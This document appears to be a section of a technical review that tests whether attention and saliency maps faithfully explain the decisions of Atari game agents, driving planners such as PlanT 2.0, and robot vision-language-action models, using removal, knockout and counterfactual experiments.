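Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 games. Its attention weights usually fell on the player's character, enemies and the displayed score. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, they swept along the paths the character could take next, and the agent chose another path if a ghost was on the first. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention moved with the player's ship, one on each side, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip wires.

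The agent played well by 2019 standards despite the bottleneck. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score, its median over the games was 407%, compared with 285% for a deeper network without attention. The results varied greatly between games. In Seaquest the agent scored 547% and the other network 9%, but in Chopper Command the agent scored 12% and the other network 5,885%.

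Computing the queries from the agent's memory raised the median on seven games from 275% with fixed queries to 541%, although fixed queries did better in Seaquest.

### How Mott and colleagues tested their maps

Mott and colleagues wanted to know whether attention influences the agent's actions or merely accompanies them. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, they pasted an extra fish into the image at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again.

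In an ordinary network, this would show only that the fish affected both the map and the action. The bottleneck makes the result more informative, because information about the fish could reach the policy only through the weighted sums. But the demonstration is a single sequence and doesn't test the trip wires or the path scanning.

They also tested whether the darker parts of the maps matter by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero and rescaling the others. Scores in four games did not get worse, so a viewer can ignore the dark areas, at least in those games. The test doesn't show that the agent needs the bright areas, because testing that would require removing the bright areas instead.

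Finally, they compared attention with a map made by blurring the image around one pixel at a time:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi(X'_{ij}) - \pi(X)\|^2$$

Here $X$ is the image, $X'_{ij}$ is the same image blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi$ gives the policy's output. In Mott and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man example, the areas where blurring changed the policy matched one of the attention maps, and the areas where it changed the agent's estimate of future reward matched another, the one that swept along possible paths. This is good evidence that the two maps had different uses in that example, but the paper gives no figure for how often such matches occur.

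### Testing the stories told from saliency maps

A saliency map marks the regions of an image that are supposed to matter to a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers:

| Type of map | What it measures | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims tested further |
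|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Gradient of the output for each pixel | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | Change in the output after blurring a region | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | Change in the output after covering an object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Five of the nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues. The fish and the removal test don't change the zero, because neither tested a specific claim such as the one about trip wires. Some claims in the review were hard to test at all. For example, one paper had claimed that an agent noticed a diver and mistook it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could disprove such a claim.

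They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result. An experimenter can then change the game and test the prediction. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state, so the edited screens are ones the game could draw.

Their most informative experiment used Amidar, in which the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a familiar sequence of moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

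- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They played 50 games under each condition and recorded the reward and the saliency of the score over the first 1,000 time steps. The agent earned less reward in all four conditions, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. Across the three types of map they tested, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was never above 0.29.

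The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it affected the agent's play, but they could not show how the agent used it. Nearly the same map accompanied good play and early death, so the map can't explain the difference. The experiment also doesn't prove that the agent used the score as a guide. A score that counts down from 3,000 is unlike anything in training and might have disrupted the agent for that reason alone.

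Experiments gave less support to two other explanations. In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks was highly salient, which seemed to confirm a popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball at such gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways, the gap became less or more salient depending on the direction, so its saliency was partly due to its position. In Amidar, enemies near the player had looked more salient than distant ones, but moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their saliency.

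Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest explanations but not establish them. Their review covers attention, but their experiments used Jacobian, perturbation and object maps from agents without an attention layer, so the experiments don't show that attention weights fail in the same way. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated edits would work poorly on agents with memory, such as the one Mott and colleagues built.

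An experimenter could still test the trip wires in that agent by letting a bullet approach the ship, removing the attention weight at the trip wire and checking whether the agent still dodges. Removing the same amount of weight elsewhere would serve as a control.

### Predicting actions from an explanation

Two of the three tested claims in the review came from Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. Their agent uses attention differently. It stores 20 keys for each action, and each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25, which stands for an amount of future reward. The agent compares its embedding of the screen with the keys and computes the expected reward of action $a$ as

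$$Q(a) = \sum_i w_i^a\, v_i$$

where $w_i^a$ are the attention weights for that action and $v_i$ are the fixed values. With values of −25, 0 and 25, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for moving right give an expected reward of 15. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for moving left give 0, so the agent moves right.

Two of the usual objections don't apply to these weights. Each action has its own set, and because the values are fixed and known, the weights determine the expected rewards exactly. But a key is a list of 256 numbers that means nothing to a person, so an explanation such as "the agent moved right because the screen resembled key 14" is true but unhelpful.

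Annasamy and Sycara therefore trained a network to turn each key into an image. In Ms. Pac-Man, the images contained yellow blobs in various places, which suggested that the agent had memorised positions of the player's character. To test the images, they compared the current screen with each one by cosine similarity, converted the similarities into weights with a softmax and used those weights to choose an action. They measured agreement, the share of time steps on which this action matched the agent's.

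The best agreement was 30.8%, or 19.9% when the agent used smaller grey screens. Choosing at random among the nine actions would give about 11%. Always choosing the agent's most frequent action is a stricter baseline and would give more than 20%, because three actions made up nearly 65% of its moves. The images thus explain few of the decisions, although the low agreement may be partly due to comparing screens by cosine similarity. Screens from one game share most of their pixels, so their similarities are probably all high and hard to tell apart.

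A direct test gave more support to the idea that the agent had memorised its route. Annasamy and Sycara added an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored it and continued on its usual route, with its attention concentrated on a few keys.

In 2020, other researchers extended the use of agreement in a method called action reconstruction. The method turns an explanation into a function meant to mimic the agent, and agreement measures how well the function reproduces the agent's actions. In several Atari games, functions built from perturbation maps did better than those built from other kinds of saliency map, and had higher agreement than the attention network of Annasamy and Sycara.

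This is a useful test because an explanation that can't predict what an agent does is probably missing something. But the attention in this comparison is over stored keys, so the result is only weak evidence about maps of the screen like those of Mott and colleagues. High agreement also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a function can predict an action from something that merely accompanies its cause.

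### Maps that look right

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, aimed to make attention maps easier to read. They observed that the bright spots in Mott and colleagues' maps often sit beside an object instead of on it. One reason is that vision networks usually read overlapping squares of the image. For example, squares 8 pixels wide, placed every 4 pixels, give 20 positions across an 84-pixel screen. Stretching those 20 positions over the screen makes each one 4.2 pixels wide. The last square covers the final 8 pixels, but the map shows its weight only on the final 4.2.

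The Interpretable Feature Extractor reads the screen in squares that don't overlap, so each attention weight belongs to one patch of the screen. It multiplies each patch's features by the weight and passes the weighted grid, without adding the patches together, through further layers with overlapping squares, which help the agent learn. These layers can combine the patches in complicated ways, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the action.

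Pham and Cangelosi tested the design on 57 Atari games, where its more readable maps came with little loss in performance. The median score was about 157% of human level, compared with 146% for a similar network with overlapping squares, and the means were 944% and 955% respectively. These figures assume that the column headings in their table are swapped, as they appear to be.

Pham and Cangelosi note that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists, and they say they can "intuitively claim" that their maps are clear and accurate in every game. They base this on a visual comparison with other maps. They did not cover the highlighted objects or replace the attention weights to see whether the agent's actions changed.

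Two of Pham and Cangelosi's observations give some reason for doubt. The maps were clear regardless of how well the agent scored, and they still highlighted objects when an agent trained on one game received screens from another. Pham and Cangelosi take this as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that the weights highlight anything that looks like an object, whether or not it matters to the agent's choice.

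Comparing a map with where human players look is a more objective way to judge whether it looks right. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' perturbation maps with a model of where expert players look. The average correlation over six games was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards. The correlation also rose and fell with the agents' scores.

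That makes human gaze a reasonable but incomplete guide to what a good player needs. Guo and colleagues point out that people can keep track of things without looking at them. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* shows how much this matters in a 2025 experiment that hid parts of the screen from agents in training. Agents learned about as well as usual when they saw only the areas highlighted by attention maps derived from human play, but did poorly when predicted gaze determined what they saw.

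### Following attention through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compute the "attention" they track using layer-wise relevance propagation, not attention weights. This method starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 4 and 2. Repeating this back to the screen gives every pixel a share of the output.

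For each object, Beylier and colleagues add up its pixels' shares of the attention and average the total over a fixed set of 50 screens. They calculate the resulting profile, such as 60% bricks and 20% ball, repeatedly during training. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the profile comes from the network.

Ten agents were trained with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score towards the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to estimate the reward of each action, later returned their attention to the bricks. They ended with about 60% of it there, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly.

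Beylier and colleagues say that profiles alone can't establish whether an agent uses a feature, so they changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little attention in any profile, did not hurt any agent's performance. These results are much better evidence than a map that looks right, because the profiles distinguished the agents that would fail from those that wouldn't, and the harmless changes show that the failing agents would not have failed with just any new colour.

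The test supports a claim about what an agent relies on in general, not about why it made a particular move. It also compares only four algorithms, which differ in other ways besides their profiles.

A second experiment used two-ball versions of Pong. In one version only the first ball affected the reward, and in another hitting the second ball also earned reward. When agents could reach only one of the balls, they usually went for the one with the larger share of their attention, even after the balls swapped colours. This shows that attention profiles can predict preferences, though the reward may have shaped the attention and the preference separately.

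The last experiment used a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons. The agents relied more on the sensed position of the arm than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, and trained new agents with buttons that moved. These agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons, which fits the suspicion, but they performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 instead of 76.4. Moving the buttons for the original agents, without retraining them, would have tested directly whether they had memorised the positions.

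## Attention and object relevance in driving policies

An attention map of a street scene highlights what a driving policy weights most heavily, and viewers naturally assume the car is reacting to it. Researchers can check this by deleting an object from the scene and seeing whether the policy steers or brakes differently. Three studies between 2017 and 2026 examined this assumption in different ways and reached different conclusions.

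### Masking what a steering network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict a human driver's steering from a front camera. The network turns each image into a 10-by-20 grid of vectors, and an attention layer gives each vector a weight. The network then multiplies each vector by its weight and joins the results into one long vector instead of adding them, which made its predictions more accurate.

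The attention maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and cars ahead. But Kim and Canny expected some highlighted regions to be irrelevant, because attention has to keep anything that might matter so that later layers can determine whether it does. For example, the network attends to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

They therefore added a filter that groups the bright parts of the map into regions, blacks out each region in the image, and keeps only the regions whose removal makes the steering prediction worse. The filter rejected 62% of the attended regions in recordings from the company Comma.ai and 58% in highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre.

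Most attended regions thus had no measured effect, but the filter measures loss of accuracy rather than change in the output. Suppose the network steers 5 degrees too far left, and blacking out a region makes it steer 5 degrees too far right. The steering has changed by 10 degrees but the error is the same size, so the filter would reject the region. The filter also tests only regions with high attention, so it can't find influential regions with low attention.

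*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) reports the same problem in a Waymo network that plans from a top-down drawing of the scene. Ordinary attention highlighted everything that might matter. Kim and Bansal got much sparser maps by compressing the attended information into one small vector and giving the network the road layout separately. But they warn that a network that must also predict how other road users will move has to attend to all of them. A car can therefore have a large weight because the network needs to predict its movement, even if that prediction has nothing to do with how the network steers.

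### PlanT's attention as a guide for another driver

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of deciding which object a bright region belongs to, because its policy receives a list of objects instead of an image. The policy is a transformer that drives in the CARLA simulator. Each vehicle and each segment of the planned route is one token, and a vehicle's token describes its position, orientation, size and speed. An extra token gathers information from all the others, and a small recurrent network turns it into four waypoints for the car to follow. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based expert program with access to information that PlanT doesn't get, such as the other vehicles' actions.

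A vehicle's relevance score is the attention weight it receives from the extra token, summed over all heads and layers. To test these scores, Renz and colleagues ran the rule-based expert with only the highest-scoring vehicle visible and compared its driving score with the one it got when every vehicle was visible. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

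The expert kept 96.8% of its normal score when it saw only the vehicle PlanT attended to most, and 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. Renz and colleagues also selected a vehicle using PlanCNN, a convolutional planner without attention. They removed each vehicle in turn from PlanCNN's input and chose the one whose removal changed the planned waypoints most. The expert kept 82.8% of its score when it saw only that vehicle.

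PlanT's attention is evidently a good indicator of which vehicle a careful driver has to avoid. In one scene, it was higher on a distant car that PlanT would have hit without braking than on two nearer cars that were pulling away fast. It was sometimes wrong, for example when it was concentrated on a car close behind instead of the relevant one.

The test doesn't show that the chosen vehicle affected PlanT's driving, because the expert is driving, not PlanT. Suppose PlanT would stop at a red light while attending most to a car crossing in front of it. The expert would drive safely with that car in view, so the test would count the choice as a success, even though PlanT would have stopped without the car. The attention weights couldn't reflect the red light's effect, because PlanT adds the traffic light's state after the transformer.

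The test also doesn't penalize irrelevant choices when the road is clear, because the expert drives equally well whichever distant vehicle it sees. The comparison with PlanCNN changes both the planner and the ranking method. Ranking vehicles by how much removing each one changes PlanT's waypoints would have shown whether PlanT's attention agrees with that ranking.

### What human drivers would watch

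Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) compared PlanT's attention with human judgement in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*. They showed 409 short CARLA videos to licensed drivers and asked which vehicles and pedestrians the drivers would watch if they had to take over the car. At least five people marked each video, and an object counted as important if three or more chose it.

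The comparison uses average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every important object above every unimportant one. PlanT's attention scored 0.572, while ranking objects from nearest to farthest scored 0.630. In the earlier test with the rule-based expert, the nearest-vehicle rule did far worse than attention, so even two safety-related standards can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Later work cites this study as evidence that PlanT's attention is an accurate guide to relevance for safety, but this overstates the result, since ranking by distance scored higher.

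Gupta and colleagues also ranked vehicles by how much removing each one changed the planned path of LAV, another driving system. This ranking scored only 0.466. Their best method, which scored 0.710, added a check for collisions that would occur if a vehicle suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes. People watch vehicles that might become dangerous, and these may have no effect on the current plan.

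*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that approaches a junction and stops to give way. The human labels mark the car as important, but it didn't change the path planned by Autoware, an open-source driving system, by even a centimetre. An explanation of what Autoware did should therefore leave the car out, although a warning system should probably still highlight it.

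### Measuring influence on PlanT 2.0

In *Attention Is Not Relevance* (November 2026), Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested attention directly against its influence on the policy. They used PlanT 2.0 (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), which added tokens for pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and obstacles to PlanT. It outputs eight waypoints covering two seconds and a path of 20 points spaced a metre apart. The third and fourth waypoints determine the car's speed, and the path determines its steering.

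Lusvarghi and Gozalvez generated more than 80,000 simulated scenes on two CARLA maps. In each scene they removed one object at a time, reran PlanT 2.0 and computed the object's relevance:

$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in planned speed, and ADE (average displacement error) is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. An object is relevant if $R$ is greater than 1. Because $R$ is the larger of the two terms, an object can be relevant by making the car either brake or swerve.

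The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's plan can change when it receives the same objects in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at their 99th percentile.

They computed attention scores in three ways:

- **Last** averages the heads in the final layer.
- **Sum** adds the weights from all heads and layers, as in the original PlanT.
- **Rollout** multiplies the layers' averaged weights together to trace attention back to the input.

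In each case, an object's score is the total attention it receives from the 20 points on the path and the two waypoints that set the speed.

To turn scores into classes, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez rank the objects by score and divide each score by the next one down. Starting from the top, they find the first ratio that exceeds a threshold β and classify every object above that gap as relevant. If no ratio exceeds β, they classify no object as relevant.

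### One scene at an intersection

One published example shows PlanT 2.0 at an intersection, with one car ahead of it leaving and another crossing its path. The version below adds a parked car for comparison and uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. With every object present, the planned speed is 4.0 m/s.

| Object removed | New planned speed | Δv | ADE | R | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
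| Car ahead | 4.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Crossing car | 9.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Parked car | 4.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The crossing car is the only relevant object. Its speed term is 5.0/2.0 = 2.5 and its path term is 0.60/1.5 = 0.4, so its $R$ is 2.5.

The ratios between successive attention scores are 3.0/1.4 = 2.1 and 1.4/1.2 = 1.2. The first ratio exceeds the threshold with β at either 1.1 or 2.0, so the rule selects only the car ahead. That car is irrelevant, and the rule misses the one relevant object, as in the published example.

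### Results by road type

Recall is the share of relevant objects that the attention rule finds, and precision is the share of the objects it selects that are relevant. The Last rule had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold, which is consistent with tokens mixing in later layers. Sum had the best recall, and Rollout had the best precision.

The table gives the results for Sum at the thresholds where its recall and precision were highest overall.

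| Road type | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected | Precision, two objects selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | none in the data | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

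The recall columns use β = 1.1 and the precision columns β = 2.0. When the rule selected a single object at β = 2.0, that object had more than twice the attention score of any other. Yet removing it changed PlanT 2.0's plan by more than the noise floor in only about a quarter of cases on straight roads and half at intersections.

The reverse inference works much better. When exactly one object was relevant, attention usually highlighted it. This fits the earlier test with the rule-based expert, which penalized attention for missing the important vehicle but not for highlighting a harmless one.

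On a straight road with one lane, only the car directly ahead is likely to matter, and attention usually favours that car. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 learned this pattern from PDM-Lite, the expert used in its training, which sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. Favouring the car ahead gives high recall but low precision, because a car that is pulling away doesn't require braking.

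At an intersection, the car that matters may come from the side, so attention, which favours the car ahead, finds fewer of the relevant objects. Its precision is about twice as high there, however, because more of the surrounding cars affect the plan. On roads with several lanes, attention also tends to miss one of two relevant cars. In another published example, two slow cars block both lanes and force PlanT 2.0 to slow down, but the rule selects only the one in PlanT 2.0's lane.

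Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention is a correlational measure of relevance, not a causal one. They compare the three attention methods with each other but not with a simple rule such as always selecting the car ahead. That comparison would show whether the weights provide any information beyond an object's position.

### How much the scoring rules matter

In scenes with two relevant objects, recall is close to 50% on every road type where such scenes occur. A rule that selected one relevant object and nothing else in each scene would score exactly 50%. The low recall may therefore come from selecting too few objects from a good ranking.

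Suppose four cars have scores of 0.30, 0.26, 0.10 and 0.09, and the first two are relevant. The ratios of each score to the next are 1.15, 2.6 and 1.11. With β = 1.1 the rule stops after the first car, for a recall of 50%, and with β = 2.0 it stops after the second, for a recall of 100%, even though the ranking is perfect in both cases. Raising β can therefore enlarge the selection in one scene, but it lowers recall overall because more scenes have no ratio large enough for the rule to select anything. Reporting how often the two relevant objects ranked in the top two would separate errors in the ranking from errors in the cut-off.

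Adding the speed and path scores may also rank the cars that make PlanT 2.0 brake too low, because only two of the 22 terms concern speed. In one layer, a car could receive a weight of 0.5 from each of the two speed waypoints and 0.01 from each of the 20 path points, for a total of 1.2. Another car with no weight from the speed waypoints and 0.1 from each path point would score 2.0 and rank higher. The relevance formula treats speed and path separately, so ranking the objects separately for each would make the comparison fairer.

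The noise floors also affect the results. The floor for speed changes is 2.0 m/s, or about 7 km/h, so a car that makes PlanT 2.0 slow down by 5 km/h counts as irrelevant. If attention selects that car, the study records a false positive. Averaging the plan over several random orders of the objects would reduce the noise and allow a lower floor.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how sharply the two measures separate relevant from irrelevant objects. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones, using only scenes where all three attention methods had found every relevant object. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times higher for $R$ than for attention. Attention is therefore spread more evenly over the objects, but it can still rank them correctly when their scores are close together.

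### When removing one object changes nothing

Redundant causes are a problem when object removal is the standard, as they were in the text classifiers. Lusvarghi and colleagues had described this problem themselves a few months earlier. A car turning left at a T-junction has to wait for two approaching cars. If either one is removed, the turning car still has to wait for the other, so removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters.

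Such cases make attention look less accurate than it is, because the study counts a false positive if attention favours one of the approaching cars. A slow queue on a single-lane road could have the same effect, because removing the car directly ahead leaves another slow car in front. In an unknown number of scenes, therefore, the standard wrongly marks correct attention as an error.

In their earlier study, Lusvarghi and colleagues solved the problem by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. Either approaching car alone makes the driver wait, so both are relevant. But this method fails when two causes have an effect only together, like the slow cars blocking both lanes. The table applies to a policy that changes lanes whenever it can.

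| Scene | Removing one car at a time | Adding one car to an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars approach a T-junction | Neither is relevant | Both are relevant |
| Two slow cars block both lanes | Both are relevant | Only the car in the same lane is relevant |

In the second scene, a slow car in the other lane would make no difference by itself, because it matters only when it prevents overtaking. Testing pairs of cars as well as single ones would cover both scenes. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs. Testing them all is feasible for a small planner like PlanT 2.0, but repeating this over 80,000 scenes would take a lot of computation.

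A driving policy's decision can depend on things other than the surrounding objects, and ranking those objects, by attention or by the effect of removing them, can't reveal those other influences. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed PlanT 2.0 behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic and rotated its car, as if it had started to pull out. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, even though the traffic was still coming. In the training data, the expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so the policy had learned to associate being at an angle with driving at normal speed.

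They also found that PlanT 2.0 reacts to the traffic cones at roadworks and ignores the warning sign in front of them. When they removed the cones, the model no longer steered around the sign. Removing a single cone might have changed nothing, because the others would still be there.

### Removal tests on other driving models

Several studies from 2026 apply similar tests to policies that work from camera images. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to replace objects in 210 real street scenes with plausible background, then measured how far this moved the path planned by Nvidia's Alpamayo 1. Some results were sensible. Erasing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 m on average, compared with 0.23 m for a green one.

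The rankings within a scene were much less reliable. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, and Panda and colleagues ran the test with three random seeds. Fewer than 6% of objects kept the same rank in every run, and only about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. An attention map would have looked inaccurate against any one of these rankings, partly because the rankings themselves were unreliable. This supports using noise floors, even if those for PlanT 2.0 are high.

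Panda and colleagues also suspect that redundant cues are common, for example when a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights are each a reason for the car to stop. They found that an object's influence on the model doesn't indicate whether the object improves its driving. In 49% of cases, erasing an object brought the best of the model's paths closer to the one the human driver took.

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score regions of the images from six cameras by how sufficient and how necessary they are for the planned path. Testing sufficiency is like adding one object to an empty road, and testing necessity is like removing one from the scene, so using both can give some credit to redundant causes that removal alone would miss. They chose this method partly because they doubt that attention is faithful in planners with many components, but they don't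 test attention.

Three statistics describing the concentration of the resulting maps helped to predict which paths would hit something. Given one path that would and one that wouldn't, they ranked the colliding path as riskier about 77% of the time, averaged over three planners. Counts and positions of the objects in the scene did so only 55% to 64% of the time. A map can therefore help to predict failures without showing which object caused them.

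Object removal can also test the written reasoning that some driving models produce. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that after an object was removed from the images, the written reasoning of three such models stopped mentioning it, but the planned path didn't always match the manoeuvre that the new reasoning described.

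## Attention in robot policies that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. Most are transformers trained first on images and text, then on recordings of robots. They can attend to the words as well as the images, so a heatmap over the image shows only part of their attention.

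*LaST-R1* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. An encoder turns the camera image into tokens, and a language model processes these together with the tokens of the instruction. Each movement of a one-armed robot consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. The model outputs each number as one of 256 possible action tokens. It generates eight movements at a time, which takes 56 tokens.

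### Heatmaps as evidence of grounding

Papers that introduce such models often include heatmaps of the attention from the actions to the image. If the bright spots lie on the right object, researchers may present this as evidence that the model is interpretable, or that it is grounded, meaning its actions depend on what the instruction refers to.

In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with the help of a world model, a second network that predicts the results of actions. The world model had learned from both failed and successful attempts. The paper's heatmaps are bright on the gripper and the objects it handles, and the researchers credit the model with "high interpretability". The maps colour only the top 3% to 10% of the attention, so most of the weight could lie elsewhere without a viewer noticing.

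Their tests support other claims. The policy succeeded in 98.4% of trials on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, compared with 96.5% when trained without the world model. A simple classifier could also distinguish failed episodes from successful ones using the world model's predictions. But the policy does not use the world model to control the robot after training, and none of the tests changed the attention in the maps.

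Chen and colleagues' model generates a few extra vectors as a form of reasoning before it acts. They compared heatmaps from several versions of the model using Grad-CAM, which emphasizes places where a small change would affect the output. In four example episodes, the attention of a version without the reasoning step was scattered. Reinforcement learning made that version attend mostly to the area around the gripper. The full model's attention moved from the object to the place where the robot had to put it.

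The full model also succeeded in 99.9% of trials, compared with 95.2% for the version that had reinforcement learning but no reasoning step. The model with more focused attention performed better, but the differences in design and training could have caused both the focus and the performance. Chen and colleagues did not change the attention in a trained model, which would be necessary to show that the attention itself helped.

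### Attention knockout

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did make such changes in *VLA-Trace*, using attention knockout, which blocks attention from one group of tokens to another by setting the scores between them to −∞ before the softmax. A blocked token gets a weight of 0, and the other weights grow in proportion. For example, if the scores are 2, 1 and 0, blocking the first token changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. This is the same calculation as Serrano and Smith's removal with rescaling, but the change now also affects later layers.

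Shi and colleagues focused on two models. OpenVLA outputs action tokens one at a time. π0.5 has a separate part, called the action expert, that starts from random numbers and refines them into a series of movements. Both models first process the images and the instruction, then attend to the resulting vectors while generating actions.

The two models mix images and text differently in the first stage. In π0.5, image tokens and text tokens attend to each other. In OpenVLA, the image comes first and tokens can't attend to later ones, so text tokens can take in information from the image, but image tokens can't take in information from the text.

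The experiments used four groups of ten LIBERO tasks. LIBERO-10 has longer tasks that usually involve two steps. The other three groups test whether a policy can handle different goals, spatial arrangements and objects. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes per group when Shi and colleagues blocked attention in every layer during action generation.

| Model and blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
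|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5, actions to images | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, actions to text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, actions to images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

π0.5 almost always fails if its actions can't attend to the images. On LIBERO-10, blocking this attention around a single layer was enough to cut its success rate to 4%. Blocking attention to the text mattered much less, except on LIBERO-10 when the block covered every layer. OpenVLA never succeeded without attention to the text, but sometimes did without attention to the images.

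#### Text that isn't the instruction

The fall to 39% on LIBERO-10 overstates how much π0.5 needs to attend to the instruction's words, because the blocked text also included a marker at the start and a line break at the end. Blocking only the instruction left a success rate of 86%, while blocking only the marker and line break left 57.5%. Neither of these two tokens has a meaning that could guide the robot, so their importance must come from how the network uses them, possibly as attention sinks, though Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

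OpenVLA's text includes the instruction inside a fixed question about what the robot should do. The experiment blocked the question and the instruction together, so the 0% result doesn't show which of them OpenVLA needs.

#### Information that takes another route

π0.5 can follow an instruction without attending to its words while generating actions, because the image tokens may already contain it. The Goal tasks show this best, since they all take place in the same kitchen and only the instruction identifies the task. π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% of them with attention to the text blocked. When Shi and colleagues instead stopped image and text tokens from attending to each other in the first stage, success fell to 11.5%, even though the actions could still attend to the text. A policy that always performed the same one of the ten tasks would score 10%.

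Conversely, OpenVLA appears to get much of its information about the image through the text tokens. When Shi and colleagues cut off the image in the first stage, OpenVLA failed every time, although its actions could still attend to the image later. In both models, then, the kind of token that receives attention is a poor guide to the kind of information the action depends on.

#### When blocking more does less harm

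Even a large drop in success after a knockout may not show that the policy needs the blocked attention. When Shi and colleagues stopped images and text from mixing in π0.5, its success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to 0%, but it rose to 71.5% after they also blocked attention from the actions to the text.

A likely reason is that text vectors computed without the image are unlike any the action expert received in training, and cause errors until the second block removes them. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Since the instruction no longer had a direct route to the actions, the 71.5% also suggests that the scene alone is often enough to determine what to do in LIBERO-10. On the Goal tasks, where the scene isn't enough to determine the task, the same double block left only 10.5%.

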